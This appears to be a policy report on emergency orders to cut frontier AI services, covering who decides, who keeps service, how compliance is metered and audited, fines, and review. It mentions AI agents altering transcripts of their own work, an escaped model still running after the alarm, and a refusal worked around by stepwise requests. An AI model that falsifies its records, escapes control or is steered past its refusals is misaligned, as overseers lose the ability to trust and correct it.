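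| **Head of government** | Hours | Depends on advisers | Lowest | Highest democratic mandate | The whole country, with influence abroad |
| **Court** | Hours to weeks | Low | Highest | High | The parties to the case |
| **International body** | Probably days or longer | Could be good | Depends on its members | Needs a treaty | Potentially worldwide |

A specialist agency is the best candidate to order an industry-wide cut, though no candidate does well in every column. It could keep a trained official on duty who, like Sliney, would not need a minister's permission to act. The official should be able to order every frontier company and compute provider to cut back for a short, fixed time, and should need a court's approval to extend the order. The president should be able to ask for a cut but not to order one alone. The government could then act within minutes, and it would be much harder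 for a politician to keep a disliked company closed.

Such an agency would take years to build. If Congress wants a power it can use in 2027, Homeland Security is the most realistic holder, advised by model testers from the Commerce Department. The Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security most of the tools it needs to stop a single company. To stop several at once, the Secretary would need the wider authority in the table of changes, which would be more dangerous if misused than the one Congress is now considering.

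## Which users keep service, and what a cut costs

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, its customers could still use its other models or switch to OpenAI or Google. The State of AI reports that tasks in progress failed, while new requests went to a weaker Claude model. An industry-wide cut would remove most of these alternatives, so a business that had signed up with three AI companies as a precaution could find all three slow or unavailable in the same hour. Whoever orders such a cut therefore has to decide which users keep service.

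### Three services fail on one morning

The closest thing to a rehearsal for an emergency cutback was a set of accidental outages. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok all developed faults within about an hour and a half, and the companies reported fixes two to three hours later, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, blamed Grok's failure on an outage at its Memphis data centre and apologised to the other companies that rent computing power from it. Anthropic had agreed in May to rent a whole SpaceX data centre, so the same outage may have contributed to Claude's problems, but nobody has confirmed this. OpenAI blamed its own routing error.

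Some users suspected that people locked out of Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT. This is unproven, but a staggered cut could cause the same kind of overload. Customers of the first companies to cut back would move to the others, whose servers might then fail before those companies could reduce service in an orderly way.

ChatGPT's failure alone drew more than 340,000 reports on the outage-tracking site Downdetector, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. The coding tool Cursor also had trouble, even though it uses models from several companies, because Grok and Claude had failed at the same time.

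Shorter and smaller failures are common. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) describes an analysis of US Downdetector data by Ookla, a network-testing company. Ookla counted the days when user reports of problems with a leading AI service exceeded ten times their normal level. There were six in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. Because these counts are based on complaints, they are a better measure of how many people noticed a failure than of how long it lasted. *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* (Zahn, 2026) put total downtime over 90 days at 8 hours for ChatGPT and 13 for Claude. A one-day suspension would therefore last three times as long as all of ChatGPT's downtime in those 90 days, and rival services would be down at the same time.

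### Who is hurt first

A cut does harm soonest where AI is part of a task that cannot wait. An agent stopped halfway through a payment causes trouble within seconds, and a security team using a model to trace an intruder loses that help during the attack. A software company mostly loses time if its programmers have to write code by hand for a day.

Hospitals depend on AI more each year. TechTarget's *How health systems are winning over late adopters of AI scribes* reports an American Medical Association finding that 81% of US doctors use AI in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Becker's Hospital Review's *Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned — in a good way* reports that more than 150 emergency clinicians at Boston Children's Hospital use one each month, and that few emergency doctors there now work without one. If the scribes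 stopped, doctors could still treat patients and type their own notes, but they would see fewer patients per shift. The danger would be greater if a hospital used a model to read scans or sort patients by urgency and had no staff free to take over.

The effect of a cut on banks and emergency services also depends on how they use AI. A bank that blocks suspicious card payments with a small model on its own machines would notice little, while one that uses a frontier model to screen transfers might have to delay them. An emergency call centre could manage without automatic summaries but might struggle without live translation.

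The worst recent failure of shared software gives some idea of how much damage a cut could do. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations, airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some emergency call centres lost their dispatch systems. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, more than half of it in health care and banking. Losing whole computers is worse than losing an AI assistant, but those organisations could start repairs the same day, while organisations affected by an ordered cut would have to wait for someone else to end it.

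Nobody has published a reliable estimate of what an industry-wide AI cut would cost. In an invented example, 100 million people use frontier AI at work, each loses half an hour per day without it, and an hour of their time is worth $40. The cut then costs $2 billion a day, or $1 billion if half of the work can wait until the next day. This method misses rare, severe losses, such as a break-in that a security team would have caught with AI.

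The June withdrawal provides little hard evidence on cost. *90 Minutes To Shutdown*, an article by the security company Indusface, quotes its own chief executive, Ashish Tandon, as saying Indian businesses had learned that "a single foreign government's decision had become their outage". Other executives in the article also describe a shock, but none gives a figure for lost revenue or delayed work. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies could have come to depend on it.

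### The loss to defenders

Computer security experts made the strongest objection to the June order. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised their open letter, which had 126 signatures when SC Media reported on it. The signatories argued that programmers and security teams need AI to fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. They asked the government to restrict models only "to the minimal extent necessary". Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers.

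Katie Moussouris, who had read the research that prompted the order, described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked Fable 5 to review code for security problems, and it refused. They then asked it to fix the code and, in several manual steps, turned its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris argued that defenders do the same every day, so no company can remove the ability without making its model worse at repairing software. Anthropic's later classifier partly supports this, since it also interrupted harmless coding more often.

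Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security company Embroidery, said the letter contradicted itself. It called Mythos-class models good but "not uniquely good" at finding flaws, which makes it harder to argue that losing them was a disaster. Korman added that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway, because Anthropic offered it to only about 200 organisations. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, sided with the administration and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning", according to the law firm Steptoe.

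No one has shown that an attack succeeded because of the withdrawal, and defenders still had GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's older models. The objection is much stronger against an industry-wide cut, which would remove those substitutes too. In August, OpenAI warned in *A call for collective action on cyber defense* that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months and that defenders had limited time to repair old weaknesses. OpenAI has an interest in saying this because it sells models to defenders, but if the warning is right, defenders would lose some of that time with each day of a general suspension. A cut meant to stop break-ins should therefore leave verified security teams connected unless their own accounts are part of the problem.

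### How a power grid shares a shortage

Electricity companies have decades of experience in choosing whom to cut off. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second. If power stations fail and demand stays high, the operator has to disconnect some customers or risk a collapse of the whole grid. Engineers call these deliberate disconnections load shedding.

The grid operator first calls on reserve power stations, asks the public to use less, and has large customers switch off if they have agreed to do so for payment. If these measures are not enough, it orders local utilities to cut demand by a set amount. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, divides the total according to each utility's share of past peak demand. The share for Oncor, which serves the Dallas area, is roughly 36%, so if ERCOT orders a cut of 1,000 megawatts,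 Oncor has to disconnect about 360.

ERCOT lets the utilities choose which customers to disconnect, because they know their own lines. A utility disconnects some of its feeders, the lines that each supply roughly a neighbourhood. After a set time, often well under an hour, it reconnects them and disconnects others, so the outage rotates. It skips feeders that supply hospitals, emergency call centres or water plants, and homes that happen to be on those feeders keep their power too. It also keeps other feeders out of the rotation so that automatic switches can disconnect them within a fraction of a second if the grid begins to fail.

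Each protected feeder increases the time the others spend without power during rotating outages. If a utility has to shed 30% of its load and has protected half of its feeders, it must keep 60% of the remaining feeders off at any moment. If it has to shed 50%, all the unprotected feeders must stay off the whole time.

### Texas, February 2021

Early on 15 February 2021, power stations across Texas were failing in the cold of a severe winter storm, and ERCOT, the grid operator, began ordering cuts at 1:20 a.m. Half an hour later the grid's frequency, which should stay close to 60 hertz, fell below 59.4. Had it stayed that low for nine minutes, many more power stations would have disconnected automatically and the grid might have gone down for weeks. It recovered after about four and a half minutes because the utilities cut power to more customers.

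At the worst point they were shedding 20,000 megawatts, over a quarter of expected demand. The cuts lasted nearly three days. The joint inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets grid standards, found that more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. Many utilities had so few unprotected feeders left that they could not rotate the outages. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the economic damage at $80 billion to $130 billion.

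The utilities also cut off some of their own fuel supply. Many Texan power stations burn gas, and the wells, processing plants and compressors that deliver it need electricity. The inquiry found that most gas production and processing facilities were not on the lists of protected customers. Many owners had never filled in the form, and some had joined programmes that paid them to switch off in an emergency. Oncor had a few dozen gas facilities on its list before the storm and added more than 150 during it. Frozen equipment reduced the gas supply more than the power cuts did, but the inquiry attributed about a fifth of the lost production to loss of power, from load shedding or storm damage. Texas has since required regulators to map the gas supply chain and designate its critical parts.

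AI companies could easily repeat the mistake. A hospital often buys its AI scribe from a specialist firm, which may rent a model from a frontier developer. The developer's customer list then includes the software firm but not the hospital. If the developer protected only accounts with "hospital" in their name, it would unknowingly cut off many hospital doctors. To prevent this, each supplier would have to declare in advance how much of its use serves critical customers, and the developer would need to give that use a separate API key.

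### Cutting the power to data centres

A government could also stop AI directly by cutting off electricity to data centres. Texas Senate Bill 6, which took effect in June 2025, comes closest to allowing this. It applies to new customers that use at least 75 megawatts, a size that most large AI data centres exceed. Before a utility connects such a customer after 31 December 2025, it must have a procedure, and any necessary equipment, for cutting the customer's supply while the grid is shedding load. Critical industrial customers and critical gas facilities are exempt. The law also lets ERCOT require large customers with backup generators to run them or use less power in a grid emergency.

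The law would be of little use in an AI emergency. It applies when Texas is short of electricity, regardless of what AI models are doing. The compulsory switch does not cover data centres connected before 2026, and a developer could move its users' requests to servers in other states. If several frontier companies had most of their capacity in one place, a power cut there would affect all of them at once, but it would disrupt their customers' services as well as their training.

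The Secretary of Energy has a wider power under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. The secretary may declare an emergency because of a shortage, a sudden rise in demand or "other causes", and order companies to generate, deliver or transmit electricity as the emergency requires. The Trump administration has used the section repeatedly since May 2025 to keep old power stations open, citing growing demand, partly from data centres.

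In January 2026 the Department of Energy applied it to data centres during a winter storm, authorising grid operators in Texas, the mid-Atlantic states and the Carolinas to call on backup generators at data centres and other large sites. These orders concerned electricity and treated AI services no differently from other computing. A data centre that switches to its own generators relieves the grid while its models keep running, so a government that cut the grid supply to stop an AI service might have to wait for the generators to run out of diesel.

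An order under section 202(c) to disconnect data centres because their models were dangerous would be new. The phrase "other causes" is broad, but Congress wrote the section to keep electricity flowing, and a court might not accept that a power to require delivery includes a power to forbid it while the grid is working normally. The government would have a stronger case if AI-driven attacks were disabling the grid.

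### Four ways to share an AI cut

A grid operator short of 1,000 megawatts can close the gap by cutting any 1,000 megawatts of demand. In most AI emergencies, what people use AI for matters more than how much they use it, so cutting use by amount alone may leave the danger in place.

A cut by **equal percentages** reduces every provider's inference by the same share. This is quick to announce and looks fair to the companies, but it doesn't account for what their customers do. A cut **by risk** removes the most dangerous models or functions, such as running code, and leaves the rest. A cut **by use** depends on the purpose of each request, so a question about a patient's medicine goes through and a request for an advertising slogan waits. A **priority list** names customers who keep service regardless of what they request.

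The invented example below compares three of these methods. Four providers must cut their total inference from 1,000 units to 600. Hospitals, emergency services and security teams normally use 200 units, and Provider D sells mostly to hospitals.

| Invented example | Normal use | Of which critical users | Left after an equal 40% cut | Left if critical users come first | Left if no agent may run code |
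|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 400 | 40 | 240 | 220 | 220 |
| Provider B | 300 | 50 | 180 | 175 | 180 |
| Provider C | 200 | 30 | 120 | 115 | 110 |
| Provider D | 100 | 80 | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **200** | **600** | **600** | **600** |

Under the equal cut, Provider D has 60 units left for critical users who need 80. Even if it drops every other customer, its hospitals lose a quarter of their service. The other three providers can protect all their critical users and still give everyone else more than half of their normal service, including for non-urgent uses such as holiday planning.

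If critical users come first, they all keep full service and everyone else gets half. Provider D cuts by only 10%, and the other three together give up 30 more units than under the equal cut. That extra loss is small compared with the benefit of keeping the hospitals running. But Provider A would lose 45% of its output while a competitor lost 10%, and it might resist unless the rules were settled beforehand or the companies shared the losses.

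Both methods leave attackers who pose as ordinary customers with about half of their normal service. If the attacks depend on agents that run code, the option in the last column is much better, because it stops all 400 units of that work and leaves ordinary chat alone. It also stops security teams' agents. If those teams use 60 of the 400 units and are allowed to keep them, total use comes to 660 units, which matters only if computing power is also short.

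Cutting service by type of use is the most precise method in theory, but it is also the easiest to cheat, because anyone can tell a chatbot that they are a nurse. A request to examine attack code may come from a thief or from the victim, and in July the filters on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's requests for this reason. It is probably best to disable the dangerous function first, except for verified defenders, and to use a priority list only if total use still has to fall. The remaining service can then be shared among ordinary users by cutting each one's use by the same percentage.

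### Exemptions and false claims

Two rough priority lists emerged in the summer of 2026. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some organisations that already had Mythos Preview, an earlier version of the model, kept it after the June order, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic had invited to join, lost its promised access. Anthropic did not publish its criteria, and the outcome followed nationality more closely than need.

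The government drew up the second list when it let Mythos 5 return on 26 June. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, describe the recipients as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, reports that there were more than 100, many of them among the largest US companies. The administration did not explain how it chose them, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", Axios reported. Sam Altman objected to "the government picking the customers".

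Both lists covered one company's models and were drawn up after service had stopped. They favoured organisations that somebody in Washington or at Anthropic already knew, so a rural hospital or a small water company would have had little chance of being included. Before an emergency requires an industry-wide cut, the government should publish the categories of users who would keep service and let organisations apply. It could keep the names of approved organisations secret, since attackers would want to steal their accounts.

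Someone has to check applications for critical status. In the example above, suppose customers can declare themselves critical, and ordinary users who account for half of ordinary use do so. Their 400 units and the genuine 200 take up the entire allowance, leaving nothing for the other ordinary users. Texas utilities guard against false claims by requiring a doctor's signature before they register a household as dependent on medical equipment. Registration has to be renewed, and it does not guarantee uninterrupted power.

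AI providers could cap each priority account at its usual volume, a limit that electricity companies rarely need, so that nobody could suddenly run ten thousand agents on a hospital's key. The provider should also be able to suspend the account if it is used in an attack, after phoning a named person at the hospital. Without these checks, attackers could still get service through exempt accounts.

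### Backup plans

Even users on a priority list need to be able to work without the service. Hengesbaugh advises companies to plan for losing a model and to consider using several, but admits that this can be costly and inefficient. Steptoe warns against letting anything critical depend on a single tool. That advice would help in a repeat of June 2026, but a second frontier provider is a poor backup in an industry-wide cut, as Cursor's trouble in September suggests.

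The most dependable backup for a hospital is staff who can still do the task by hand, with printed instructions and some practice. A bank might keep an older program that handles only the essential checks. Security teams could prepare an open-weight model on their own machines, as Hugging Face had to do while it was under attack. They need to test the model on real work beforehand, since it may handle the same instructions differently. They also need to know where it runs, because the cut could also close a data centre where they rent a server.

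Owning enough chips to run a large model is expensive, and the chips may sit idle for most of the year. Smaller hospitals could share a system, or a government could pay for one. Regulators could require every critical user, in return for priority, to show once a year that it can work without frontier AI for, say, 48 hours. Officials could then give priority to fewer users and for less time, leaving more service for everyone else.

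## How compliance is checked and enforced

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a company would confirm that it had obeyed an order to cut services, and Homeland Security would verify that confirmation "through audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". (Telemetry is the measurements that machines send about their own activity.) The department could also demand documents and sworn testimony.

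The bill does not specify what such a review has to prove. In a service cut, an inspector would have to show that public service fell by the required amount, that the company did not move the freed capacity to favoured customers or its own research, and that no copy of the model is running elsewhere. The drop in public service is by far the easiest of these to check.

### Testing the public service from outside

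Inspectors can open ordinary accounts in several regions, send requests every few minutes, and record whether the service answers, how many tokens it allows and whether a disabled function still works. They can start within minutes of the order, without the company's help. They need accounts with every seller, because a cloud company may keep selling a model after its developer has stopped.

Suppose a company leaves 2% of its accounts unrestricted. A random sample of 30 accounts would have a 55% chance of including none of them, and a sample of 150 would have a 5% chance. But accounts that inspectors have just opened are not a random sample. They are new and small, so testing them can't show whether a large corporate customer with a private contract still has unrestricted access. Inspectors should also ask existing customers to run the tests.

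A company might also recognise the testers and comply only when they are testing. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. An AI provider could do something similar if inspectors always used the same accounts or questions.

Even genuine test results can mislead. If a suspended model still seems to be replying, the provider may be routing requests to a weaker model under the same name. Tests also show the limit on each account but not total use. If a provider halves every customer's allowance but most were using less than half of it, total use will hardly fall.

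A halt to internal research is much harder to observe, because no customer would notice it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts AI with nuclear power, where inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. In a data centre, they would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted from prohibited computing. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in November that outsiders struggle to judge the speed of AI progress because most research happens inside the companies, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

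Measuring how fast an AI company is improving its models takes a lot of work. METR used staff interviews and about eleven weeks of Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions still limited what METR could publish, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

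### Where the freed capacity went

A company can pass every outside test and still evade the order. For example, if it halves a public service that used 1,000 units of computing capacity, it could quietly give 200 of the 500 freed units to a few large customers and use the other 300 for training. To detect this, inspectors need evidence from inside the company or from its suppliers.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
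|---|---|---|
| **Usage records** | Tokens used by each account and model | The company writes the records and can label a favoured customer as critical or internal |
| **Cloud bills** | Chip-hours that a developer rented, as recorded by another company | Developers may pay for reserved chips they leave idle, and they get no such bill for their own data centres |
| **Electricity use** | How busy a data centre is | The total does not identify the user or the purpose |
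| **On-site inspection** | Which machines are running, and what the operators' screens display | The company may prepare for the visit, and inspectors cannot be in every data centre at once |
| **Whistleblowers and interviews** | An instruction to evade the order, which no meter records | Staff may know only part of the story, hold a grudge or keep quiet to protect their jobs |

Inspectors learn most by comparing these sources. If the company's records account for 500 units but its cloud bills and electricity use suggest 900, the company has to explain the other 400. To hide those units, the company would have to falsify records at several organisations. The comparison is less reassuring when the organisations share an interest. Amazon, for example, invests in Anthropic and sells its models. Software can also corrupt records without anyone at the company intending it, as OpenAI's agents did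 when they altered transcripts of their own work.

A meter that the company cannot tamper with would avoid some of these problems. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested one by clamping a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recording 23.4 hours of training, inference and idling. A program learned only the patterns of the declared work (inference and idling) and flagged anything different. It caught at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When training and inference alternated, it caught all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Earlier detectors, which learned from labelled examples of training, had caught as little as 43% of some disguised training.

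The method depends on a recording of permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own machine. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the program learns to treat training as permitted. When Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm threshold, the program missed one kind of hidden training completely. It still flagged obvious training, so a test with obvious training would not have exposed the fault. Kimpson used one chip and a small model, and did not test an operator who adapts the disguise to the program.

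Inspectors are more likely to get a meter on a building's power supply than on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated metering a whole building. Chips training a large model compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm that inference lacks. In the simulation, a meter taking at least two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

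Drastically varying the amount of work in each step was the best disguise. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute stretches, but a full day of metering still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, an operator using this disguise also needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. All the power data in the study came from a mathematical model, so nobody yet knows how well the method would work in a real data centre. Other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

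Both methods are meant to detect training, so they could show that a company was using a cut in service to speed up its research. They would help little against a company that kept serving favoured customers, since that is inference rather than training.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to close that gap. Inspectors would capture all traffic in and out of a data centre and store a time-stamped hash of it (a short code calculated from the data). The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches the hashes. Requests from a favoured customer would be captured too, so the company would have to account for them. The proposal is still only a design, and it covers only the data centres that inspectors know about.

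### Copies running elsewhere

Other copies are hard to rule out because an inspector has to prove that none exist. Even an honest company may be wrong about its own systems, as OpenAI was in July when it found another version of its escaped model still in use ten days after the alarm. Inspectors could demand a list of every place where the company stores the weights, compare it with cloud companies' records, and search network logs for transfers large enough to contain a model. These checks would not find a copy that someone took out months earlier and kept on undeclared machines.

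Chips that report their own location would help inspectors check compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that tracking chips by GPS is two to four years away. But the chips would need antennas, and an owner could easily fake the GPS signal.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who already work at a company would not have to spend the first hours after an order learning how its systems work, as newly arrived inspectors will. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. The Los Angeles Times reported that the team would have offices, badges and company laptops. Its members would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the training that produces them. Amodei compared them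 to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Anthropic committed to the arrangement at once, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would follow. The proposal was mainly about the pace of development, but Amodei also expected the evaluators to check whether companies follow their stated deployment practices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. That could include checking whether a company keeps a promise to cut services.

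By 15 October, six METR employees had roughly the same equipment, office space and access at Anthropic as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

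Even METR has no access to customer data. An inspector would need that data to tell whether some customers were being favoured, so METR could not fully check a service cut under these terms. Anthropic might solve the problem by giving METR each account's usage with the names removed.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. All this work concerns models in training or internal use, and none of it includes checking whether OpenAI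 has cut its service to the public.

The access is also narrower than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule would discourage anyone from reporting that the company was evading an order. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

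Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves both the individual assessors and the staff they may meet. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Apollo can report unfavourable findings, but it can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

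Apollo's team will stay for four months, so it might be gone by the time an emergency happens. Checking an industry-wide cut would also require evaluators at every company, using comparable methods. The White House Accord would not ensure this, because it sets up no common auditor or single method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. In November Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement. Perez proposes giving regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence on which a stop depends. With either change, a company could no longer end the checks by letting a contract lapse.

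### Chips that need permission to run

Some researchers want to build enforcement into the chips, so that inspectors would not have to rely on the company to carry out the order. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a chip's owner can block a stop signal sent to the chip, because the owner controls what information reaches it. The proposed alternative is a licence that an authority must keep renewing for the chip to run. To stop the chip, the authority lets the licence expire.

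*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a chip might be designed to need a current licence from an authority. Designers would scatter thousands of small security circuits among the parts that do the computing. Each circuit generates a one-time number and sends it to the authority, probably through the chip's owner. The authority returns a licence tied to that number, so the owner can't reuse an old one. Without a fresh licence, the circuit does not perform some simple but essential operation, and the chip's results become useless. An owner would have to defeat a great many circuits to get around the control.

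These are designs for future chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* suggests that a software update might add licences to some existing chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include expiring licences in their plan for a global "pause button", but acknowledge that not all of the mechanisms, particularly the hardware ones, are ready to use. Their plan is also meant to stop large training runs rather than services.

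Expiring licences suit a long halt much better than a sudden emergency cut, where the length of the licence would matter most. If licences last 30 days and expire at evenly spread times, only half the chips will have stopped 15 days after the authority ends renewals. Stopping every chip within an hour would require licences that last no more than an hour. Five million chips would then need 120 million renewals a day, and if the authority's computers failed for an hour, every hospital service that ran on those chips would shut down.

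### What a fine of $20 million a day would deter

Until such chips exist, governments have to rely on penalties. The Kill Switch Act's maximum fine for violating an emergency order is $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A company whose AI services bring in more than that takes in more each day than the largest possible fine.

| Annual revenue (illustrative) | Revenue per day | Maximum fine as a share of a day's revenue |
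|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $13.7 million | 146% |
| $25 billion | $68.5 million | 29% |
| $50 billion | $137 million | 15% |
| $100 billion | $274 million | 7% |

The largest companies could pay the maximum fines for years. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 was worth about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press, enough to cover eleven years of such fines.

A day's revenue is only a rough guide to what a company would gain by disobeying. Subscribers who pay by the month may not ask for a refund after one day without service, so a short cutback might cost the company little. But a company that stayed open while its rivals were closed could win their customers and keep many of them afterwards.

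Open defiance would be visible within minutes. If the attorney general obtained a court order, executives who ignored it would risk jail for contempt, which would probably worry them more than the fine.

Secret evasion is a different matter, because the company may never be caught. Let *g* be the company's daily gain from cheating, *F* the daily fine and *q* the probability that the government detects the cheating and imposes the fine. On money alone, cheating pays when

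*g* > *q* × *F*

Suppose a company with $50 billion in annual revenue secretly keeps a tenth of its business running, which earns it $13.7 million a day. The maximum fine deters this only if *q* is above 68%. At $100 billion, the same evasion earns $27.4 million a day, and the company gains even if it is certain to pay the maximum. The fine would often be smaller than the maximum. The Secretary can impose it only after notice and a chance for a hearing, and must consider good faith and voluntary disclosure.

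Congress could fix this by tying the fine to the company's gain. A fine of three times the revenue earned through the violation would deter a company of any size if *q* were above one third. The European Commission's maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, also grows with the company. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, it is $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of fines at the American maximum. A U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, would instead set a minimum fine of $1 million for each day that a company deploys an advanced system without meeting the bill's requirements. That minimum would be significant for a small developer, but the company with $50 billion in revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes.

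### What an order cannot reach

Even a company that fully complies cannot recall an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it. The best open-weight models are now close to the best commercial ones. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

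In mid-October, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. That figure matters more in an emergency involving hacking. If the gap has stayed about the same, around the end of 2026 open-weight models will reach the hacking ability that led the US government to restrict Fable 5 in June.

Officials still have some ways to limit the use of open-weight models. Download sites can remove a model, which stops new users but not existing ones. The largest models need many expensive chips, so many users rent machines from cloud companies, which could refuse to run a named model. The Kill Switch Act covers operators that offer a system through a hosted service, so its wording might cover a very large company that hosts an open-weight model for customers. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, he reads the Act more narrowly but did not rule out including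 open-weight models in an "alert system" later.

A foreign provider such as Moonshot or DeepSeek can ignore an American order to stop serving its customers. The US government could tell American app stores, payment companies and internet providers to block the service. This would inconvenience ordinary users, but attackers could get around it by routing their traffic through another country. Only the provider's own government could enforce an order to stop.

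A company can also avoid a cut by renting computing power in a country whose government has not joined it. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses part of this problem. It requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been using such data centres outside China to access Nvidia chips they could not import. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources.

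The rule may therefore slow the development of Chinese models and widen the open-weight gap over the coming year. It would do much less in an emergency, because it controls who may supply computing power on a large scale, and an attacker who rents a few dozen chips overseas for a weekend would probably go undetected. To stop that attacker, officials would need help from the data centre's owner or the host country's government.

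## How an order is reviewed, ended and answered for

Strong enforcement makes a mistaken order more harmful, because companies will obey it as thoroughly as a justified one. In an emergency, officials may have to act before anyone can test their evidence, so most of the protection against error and abuse has to come after services have stopped.

Perez wants every emergency order that interrupts AI agents to give reasons, set a short expiry date, state the conditions for resuming, and name who may certify that companies have met them. Anyone affected should be able to get a prompt review. None of the forty AI governance instruments in Perez's survey settles who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

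The AI Kill Switch Act, which covers one company's services at a time, includes some of these safeguards. The table compares it with a fuller procedure.

| Step | Error or abuse it guards against | Cost in speed or secrecy | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Written reasons** | A hidden motive, or an order wider than the danger | Drafting time; may reveal a weakness to attackers | No requirement |
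| **Notice to users** | Customers mistake the cut for a fault and keep retrying | Alerts attackers too | Yes, as far as practicable |
| **Preserved evidence** | Someone destroys proof of a mistake | Exposes private data; leaves a dangerous model in storage | The model's weights and telemetry |
| **Reconsideration** | A simple mistake, such as naming the wrong model | Takes officials away from the emergency | Yes, while the order stays in force |
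| **Court review** | An unlawful or political order | Takes days or weeks; secrets may leak | Yes, for the company |
| **Automatic expiry** | A cut that outlasts the danger | Attackers can wait for the end date | None |
| **Renewal on fresh evidence** | Officials extend the cut out of habit | Investigators must prepare a case during the emergency | None |
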